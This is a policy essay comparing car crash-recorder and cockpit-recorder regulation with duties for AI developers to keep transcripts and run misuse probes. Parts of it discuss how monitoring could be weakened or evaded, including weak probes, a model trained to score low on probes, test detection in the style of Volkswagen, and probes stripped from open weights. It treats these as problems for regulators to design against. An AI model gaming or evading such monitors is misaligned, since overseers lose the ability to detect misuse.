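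Florida's rule that radar guns be tested every six months is a helpful model for probes, though a probe would also need a new test after every model update. The developer should keep the exact probe, threshold and test results for as long as it keeps the record containing the score. An expert could then rerun the probe that raised the alarm, instead of a later and perhaps better one.

Evidence rules could stay as they are if the standard also let the opposing party test the probe, through a neutral expert where the developer has secrets to protect. The score also needs a careful label, because "Malicious intent: 0.93" encourages jurors to treat a classifier's output as a finding about someone's mind. A more accurate label would describe the request as similar to those that security experts had marked as attacks, and include the false positive rate for harmless requests on the same subject.

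## Why companies comply, resist or switch recorders off

Carmakers fitted crash recorders before any rule required them because the data helped them improve airbags and defend lawsuits, and because the airbag computer already did most of what a recorder does. Yet when the US regulator NHTSA required longer recordings, at an estimated cost of no more than $2.20 a car, the carmakers' trade group warned that some companies might switch recorders off. NHTSA then gave the industry four more years. AI developers also have good reasons to run probes, but the scores could be evidence that a developer had warning of a danger. A badly designed rule could therefore lead developers to weaken their probes or stop running them.

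### Recorders before the rules

GM's first recorder, in 1974, used fuses to show whether the system had sent the signal to fire the airbag. It also stored roughly how long the car had run with the airbag warning lamp on. *Recording Automotive Crash Event Data*, by Chidester, Hinch and colleagues at NHTSA and GM, explains how later recorders helped GM find out why airbags in one type of vehicle were occasionally going off for no obvious reason. The cars showed little or no damage, and the only clue was a weak correlation with gravel roads.

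The recorders showed that the airbag module had triggered these deployments after jolts of 20 milliseconds or less, typically with a speed change below 7 mph. In a real crash, the change is usually at least 12 mph and builds up over 70 to 120 milliseconds. Laboratory tests and simulations suggested that small stones or debris were hitting the underside of the car, so GM made the sensor less sensitive to such impacts.

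Crash data cost little to record. GM's 1999 module had 512 bytes of permanent memory, and other computers in the car already broadcast speed, throttle position and brake status over a shared connection. In 2006 NHTSA estimated that meeting Part 563 would add at most 17 cents to the cost of a vehicle that already had a recorder.

Chidester and colleagues also list "alleged defects & litigation" among the uses of the data. In 2010 Rusty Haight, who ran an accident-reconstruction firm, told WardsAuto that recorder data had probably helped manufacturers in court more often than not, because few cars have serious defects. He gave no figures, but GM's win in *Bachman* fits his impression.

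Recorders could also expose carmakers to lawsuits and lost sales. A class action in New Jersey alleged that GM had never told owners about the devices, and *Public Acceptability of Event Data Recorders*, published by the National Academies, warned that a consumer revolt could hurt sales. Toyota recorded data but refused to read it out for owners or their lawyers, saying that nobody had scientifically validated its reading tool.

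Chris Medwell, an engineer who specialised in recorders, told WardsAuto that Toyota had nearly agreed a deal for a publicly available tool for reading its recorders. He said the company backed out after NHTSA proposed its rules, because it preferred to wait until the law required such a tool. Toyota would not comment. If Medwell was right, the prospect of regulation delayed a step Toyota was about to take voluntarily. An AI regulator could reduce the risk of similar delays by promising that developers who adopt a draft standard early may keep using it for a fixed period.

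### The price of a longer recording

When NHTSA proposed the 20-second recording in 2022, its cost estimate covered only the extra memory, at $0.003 a vehicle, and it planned to give carmakers about a year to comply. After objections, it published a fuller estimate in December 2024.

| Cost per vehicle | Recorder with adequate hardware | Older recorder |
|---|---|---|
| Redesign and testing | $0.87 | $0.87 |
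| Better microcontroller | $0 | $1.10 |
| Memory | $0 | $0.13 |
| Assembly | $0 | $0.08 |
| Backup power | $0 | $0.02 |
| Total | $0.87 | $2.20 |

NHTSA derived the 87 cents from an estimate by the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the main trade group, that development and testing would cost each of 17 manufacturers $8.4 million, or $142.8 million in all. NHTSA divided that total by ten years' production at 16.4 million vehicles a year. The Alliance counted the whole sum in the first year and added $5.40 a vehicle for the new module, for a first-year total of $231.36 million. The two sides disagreed about the cost of the hardware, which NHTSA put at $1.33 at most, and about how to spread the cost of redesign.

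Timing explains more of the resistance than the cost per vehicle, which even at $5.40 is tiny beside the price of a car. Suppliers typically finish a new car's software 18 months before production begins. They told NHTSA that larger backup capacitors could change the circuit board and its housing, and might require new crash tests. Some makers may already have settled their recorder designs through model year 2030. FCA, the American arm of Stellantis, told NHTSA that a gradual schedule could cut its costs substantially, perhaps to zero, because new models would replace the old ones anyway.

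### How the deadline moved to 2031

In December 2024 NHTSA set a September 2027 deadline for longer recording and refused to phase the change in, pointing out that manufacturers had met much shorter deadlines in Europe and Japan. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which supported the longer recording, was among those concerned that makers would deactivate their recorders. NHTSA said it did not share that concern.

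The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, FCA and the engineering body SAE petitioned NHTSA to reconsider. In November 2025 the agency proposed the timetable that the Alliance and SAE wanted. The Alliance (2025) responded that the 2027 deadline would force extensive redesigns or, where these were not feasible, "disabling EDR [event data recorder] functionality" until the changes were ready.

NHTSA cited this risk when it adopted the new timetable in May 2026. It reasoned that a car sold with its recorder disabled would give researchers no crash data for as long as it stayed on the road. Under the timetable, a quarter of each large maker's recorder-equipped vehicles must comply from September 2028, half from September 2029, three quarters from September 2030 and all of them from September 2031.

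It is hard to judge how serious the threat was. In its letter, the Alliance didn't name any model that would lose its recorder, and FCA said that removing recorders would conflict with its goals. NHTSA admitted that it didn't know how many existing recorders had adequate hardware.

In 2004, GM, Ford, insurers and the consumer group Public Citizen warned that an if-equipped rule, which would cover only vehicles that had recorders, would encourage carmakers to remove them or delay installing them. GM asked for a mandate. NHTSA disagreed, because about two-thirds of new vehicles already had recorders and the rule would add little cost. NHTSA was right for years, and nearly every new car came to have a recorder. But carmakers could still legally remove the recorders, which gave them bargaining power two decades later. Under the mandate that NHTSA abandoned in 2019, they could still have asked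 for more time, but they could not lawfully have sold new cars without recorders.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, opposed the delay. It argued that the upgrade needed little new software or memory, and that nearly 41,000 people had died on US roads in 2023. It also objected that full compliance would come more than a decade after the date by which Congress had wanted a rule. NHTSA replied that Congress had set no compliance date and that the original timetable was too burdensome for its benefits.

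NHTSA had never put a number on those benefits because, it said, it could not work out how much of any future safety improvement to credit to better crash data. That is a real difficulty, but it meant the agency counted the savings from the delay and gave the lost data no value. It estimated the savings at $35.5 million to $89.8 million, which is two and a half years of compliance costs. Under this method, any delay looks like a gain, and a longer delay looks like a bigger one. On NHTSA's figure of 15.23 million affected vehicles a year, about 38 million will have the shorter recording because of the delay, unless makers upgrade early.

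An AI regulator should start measuring the benefit of records before it argues with developers about deadlines. It could count the investigations that failed because a transcript or an old model was missing.

### What AI developers gain and risk

Probes are a cheap way to find misuse, and Google and Anthropic adopted them without any law requiring it. Customers may also press developers to monitor their systems, since a bank that lets an agent move money will want to know how the developer watches for fraud. Insurers could charge less for a system with tested safeguards and good records, but they would first need enough claims data to price the difference.

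Records can also protect a developer in a dispute. A full transcript might show that the user gave the harmful instruction, or that the business using the model had switched off an approval step. A probe score is less useful. It helps the developer if the system raised an alarm and blocked the request, but it helps the other side if nobody acted on the alarm. So a developer could sensibly want to keep transcripts and still worry about keeping scores.

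Speed and engineering time also affect a company's decision. The probe itself adds almost no delay, but users may have to wait when it sends a request to a slower classifier. Engineers have to collect examples and retest the probe after each model update. A rival that runs no probe avoids these delays and extra work, and may attract legitimate users whose requests the probe wrongly blocked.

A common rule would reduce that last disadvantage, so a company that already runs probes might support a mandate. GM may have been in a similar position in 2004. It gave safety reasons for wanting a mandate, but it also had recorders in most of its cars, while some competitors would have had to add them. For the same reason, lawmakers should be careful if a developer recommends its own probe design as the legal standard.

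### How a rule could lead to worse probes

Suppose a law requires any developer that runs a misuse probe to keep its scores. A good probe catches most misuse, while a weak one raises few alarms of any kind. The figures below are invented and are in millions of dollars a year.

| | Good probe | Weak probe | No probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved by catching misuse | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Running the probe | −1.0 | −0.3 | 0 |
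| **Total without the law** | **3.0** | **0.7** | **0** |
| Keeping the scores | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Expected legal cost of the scores | −3.0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| **Total with the law** | **−0.5** | **−0.2** | **0** |

Without the if-equipped rule, the developer does best with the good probe. Under the rule, it does best with no probe, so the rule leads it to drop a safeguard it would otherwise have chosen. The carmakers' threat to leave out recorders worked the same way, except that removing a recorder does not remove a car's airbags.

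A flat mandate would require companies to have a probe, but a weak probe would then be the cheapest option, because it produces fewer alarms to review and fewer scores for a court to see. In the earlier example of a million sessions, 100 of them harmful, a probe that caught 95% of the harmful ones left reviewers with about 840 hours of work. A probe that catches only 20% of them, with a false positive rate of 0.01%, would raise about 120 alarms, which would take ten hours to review.

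The weaker probe misses 80 harmful sessions, while the stronger one misses five. But about one in six of the weaker probe's alarms is correct, compared with fewer than one in 100 of the stronger probe's, so a regulator that measured only the share of correct alarms would rate the weaker probe higher. A mandate therefore has to set a minimum catch rate as well as a maximum false positive rate.

Compliance would also depend on how the law defined a probe. NHTSA's 2004 draft defined a recorder so broadly that, according to several makers, almost any car with an airbag computer would have counted. A rule meant only for cars that already had recorders would have become a mandate. NHTSA narrowed the definition to devices that save a series of readings over time for retrieval after a crash. A developer could avoid an AI law that covered only classifiers of activations by switching to a monitor that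 reads text, while a law that covered every automated check would include ordinary spam filters. It would be better to define the duty by its purpose, such as detecting requests for help with cyberattacks.

### What aviation protects

Aviation regulators have dealt with the fear that safety data will be used for punishment. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not use cockpit voice recordings to fine pilots or take away their licences. The National Transportation Safety Board is not allowed to publish the audio, but it releases relevant parts of the transcript. A court can order more disclosure if the published transcript is not enough for a fair trial.

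Airlines can also join an FAA-approved programme that analyses data from routine flights. The FAA promises not to use the programme's data for enforcement against the airline or its staff, except for criminal or deliberate acts. A separate regulation, Part 193, protects safety information from public disclosure, but only if the operator submitted it voluntarily.

The FAA's *Investigative Technologies Aviation Rulemaking Committee Final Report* (2025) reports that some operators had the equipment and resources to record flight data but refused because of liability concerns. The committee wanted the FAA to extend Part 193 protection to data from mandatory monitoring programmes, so that a new mandate would not remove that protection. It also wanted limits on the use of any flight-deck recording in enforcement.

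The committee did not say how many operators refused, and its members included airlines, manufacturers and pilots' unions, which would benefit from more protection. Still, operators who expect punishment have an obvious reason not to record, and developers have a similar worry about probe scores.

The case for protecting an AI company is weaker than the case for protecting a pilot, because cockpit recordings capture individual employees at work, while probe scores concern a company's product and its customers. Broad protection could also stop an injured person from proving that the company ignored repeated warnings.

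Under a narrower version, an unreviewed alarm would not by itself prove that the company knew of a danger. Courts could still use transcripts, tool actions and evidence that the company had broken its own review policy. The protection could be limited to probes that pass independent tests. If it halved the good probe's legal cost in the example above, that probe would be worth $1 million a year to the developer. The weak probe would fail the tests, so it would still lose the developer money.

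### Comparing the other remedies

**Fines scaled to revenue** matter most for large developers, which could treat a small fixed fine as a business expense. Their effect also depends on how likely inspections are to catch violations. If a developer with $10 billion in revenue saves $20 million by not keeping records, a fine of 1% of revenue, or $100 million, makes cheating unprofitable only if the chance of getting caught is above 20%. A fine for missing scores would also fail if an if-equipped rule let the developer avoid it by dropping the probe.

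An **adverse inference**, which lets a jury assume that a missing record was unfavourable, needs no inspectors. But it works only if someone sues, and a person harmed by an AI agent may not know which company's model was involved. It suits transcripts and tool logs best, because any company that runs a model can keep them. If it applied to probe scores, it would penalise a developer that lost its scores but not one that never ran a probe.

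The phase-in could be much shorter than the one for cars. Carmakers wanted to avoid redesigning vehicles partway through production runs that last years. AI developers replace models far more often, so a rule for new models released after a certain date could cover most use within a year or two. Changes to the serving software might take longer, especially for activation fingerprints, so the fingerprints could have a later deadline.

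Small developers may need lighter requirements. The FAA committee favoured cheaper, impact-resistant recorders for many small helicopters over ones that meet the full crash standard. It reported that investigators had recovered data from about 85% of the less protected devices after accidents. A small AI company could begin by recording text, tool actions and model versions, which would be enough for many investigations. The committee also suggested funding or tax incentives for recorders on aircraft that a mandate would not cover.

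Governments can set conditions on the models they buy before a general law passes. A government could refuse to buy a model unless the developer keeps replayable records and lets an outsider test its probes. The developer could then lose the sale if it switched the probes off. The effect of these conditions is limited, though, because a developer could build a separate version for government and leave the public version unchanged.

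The best rule for recording is probably an unconditional duty to keep transcripts, enforced by revenue-based fines and an adverse inference if transcripts are missing. For probes, legal protection tied to test results should come first, because larger fines would do little to improve a probe if its scores were still the developer's main legal risk.

### Checking compliance

The 2026 rule for car recorders requires makers to report to NHTSA within 60 days of the end of each production year from 2029 to 2032. They must state how many of their recorder-equipped vehicles meet the new standard and how many don't, explain the basis for any claim of compliance, and keep the vehicles' identification numbers until the end of 2033. An AI developer could file a similar report for each model version, but a regulator would also need ways to check it.

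**Hidden test cases** show whether a probe works on conversations the developer hasn't seen. The regulator would send harmful and harmless requests through ordinary-looking accounts, so that the developer could not give them special treatment. Volkswagen did this with emissions tests, programming its diesel cars to detect the tests and cut pollution only while they were running. If a developer claims that its probe catches 90% of attacks, the regulator could send 100 hidden attacks and require the probe to catch at least 80. A probe that really catches 90% would fail less than 0.1% of the time, and one that catches only 70% would pass less than 2% of the time.

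The tests have to include long conversations as well as short requests. Developers would eventually identify some of the test accounts, so the regulator would have to replace the accounts and requests regularly.

Retesting a model after each update prevents a developer from relying on an old result for a new system. The developer could report the hash of each new version on the day it goes into service, and the regulator could run a standard set of tests. An urgent security fix shouldn't have to wait for the result, but the regulator could give a developer that failed a fixed time to repair the probe or return to the earlier version. Some tests should also use a probe hidden from the developer, in case the developer has trained the model to produce low scores.

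**Tamper-evident logs** make it hard to delete a record unnoticed. Each new record includes the hash of the one before it. If someone removes or edits record 57, its hash no longer matches the one stored in record 58. Repairing the mismatch would mean changing record 58 and every record after it. The developer sends the latest hash to an outside body each day, so it can't secretly rebuild the chain. The developer can still delete a private conversation on schedule by keeping the hash in place of the text.

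Even a perfect chain can't detect sessions that never entered the log, so a regulator also needs **completeness audits**. It can use its own test sessions for these too, because it knows exactly when they took place. If the log omitted 2% of sessions at random, the chance that 200 test sessions would all appear is 0.98<sup>200</sup>, or about 2%. Auditors could also compare the number of logged tokens with the number customers paid for, and logged tool actions with network traffic.

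Omissions may not be random. The transcripts that Anthropic missed in its July search came from a particular set of tests, and auditors would never have found that gap by sending sessions through the public product. They should therefore sample each product separately and check internal use against the company's own computing records.

### Models that other people run

These checks assume that the developer runs the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, remove any probe that came with it, and run it without a log. The developer may never learn that an incident involved its model.

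A recording duty could instead fall on whoever runs the model for others. The largest open models, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, are too big for most people's computers, so most users rely on a company that hosts them. That company handles the inputs, outputs and tool calls, so it can keep the same transcript as the developer of a closed model. A threshold based on the number of users or the volume of text would exempt hobbyists and small research groups.

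Car regulation already divides responsibility in a similar way. Some companies finish or alter another manufacturer's vehicles, and NHTSA gives them until September 2033 to meet the new recording standard. An AI company that fine-tunes an open model and sells access to it is in much the same position. It should record which weights it started from and what it changed, and retest any probe.

Replay is easier with open models because an investigator who has the transcript and the exact model version can recompute the activations without the developer's permission. Other copies of the original weights are likely to survive even if the developer deletes its own. Only modified versions need special care, since the host may have the only copy.

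Probes are harder to protect, because if a developer publishes a probe alongside its model weights, attackers can test their requests against it in private until one gets through. Each host could train its own probe and keep it secret, but small hosts may lack the training examples or staff. A regulator or an industry group could supply labelled examples to approved hosts, then test their probes on cases the hosts haven't seen.

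A law that bound only closed developers and large hosts would not reach a person who runs a smaller model at home, and it might push some harmful users towards unmonitored models. How many would move depends on how much less capable those models are, so a regulator should check the capability gap regularly before making the duties on hosted services much stricter.
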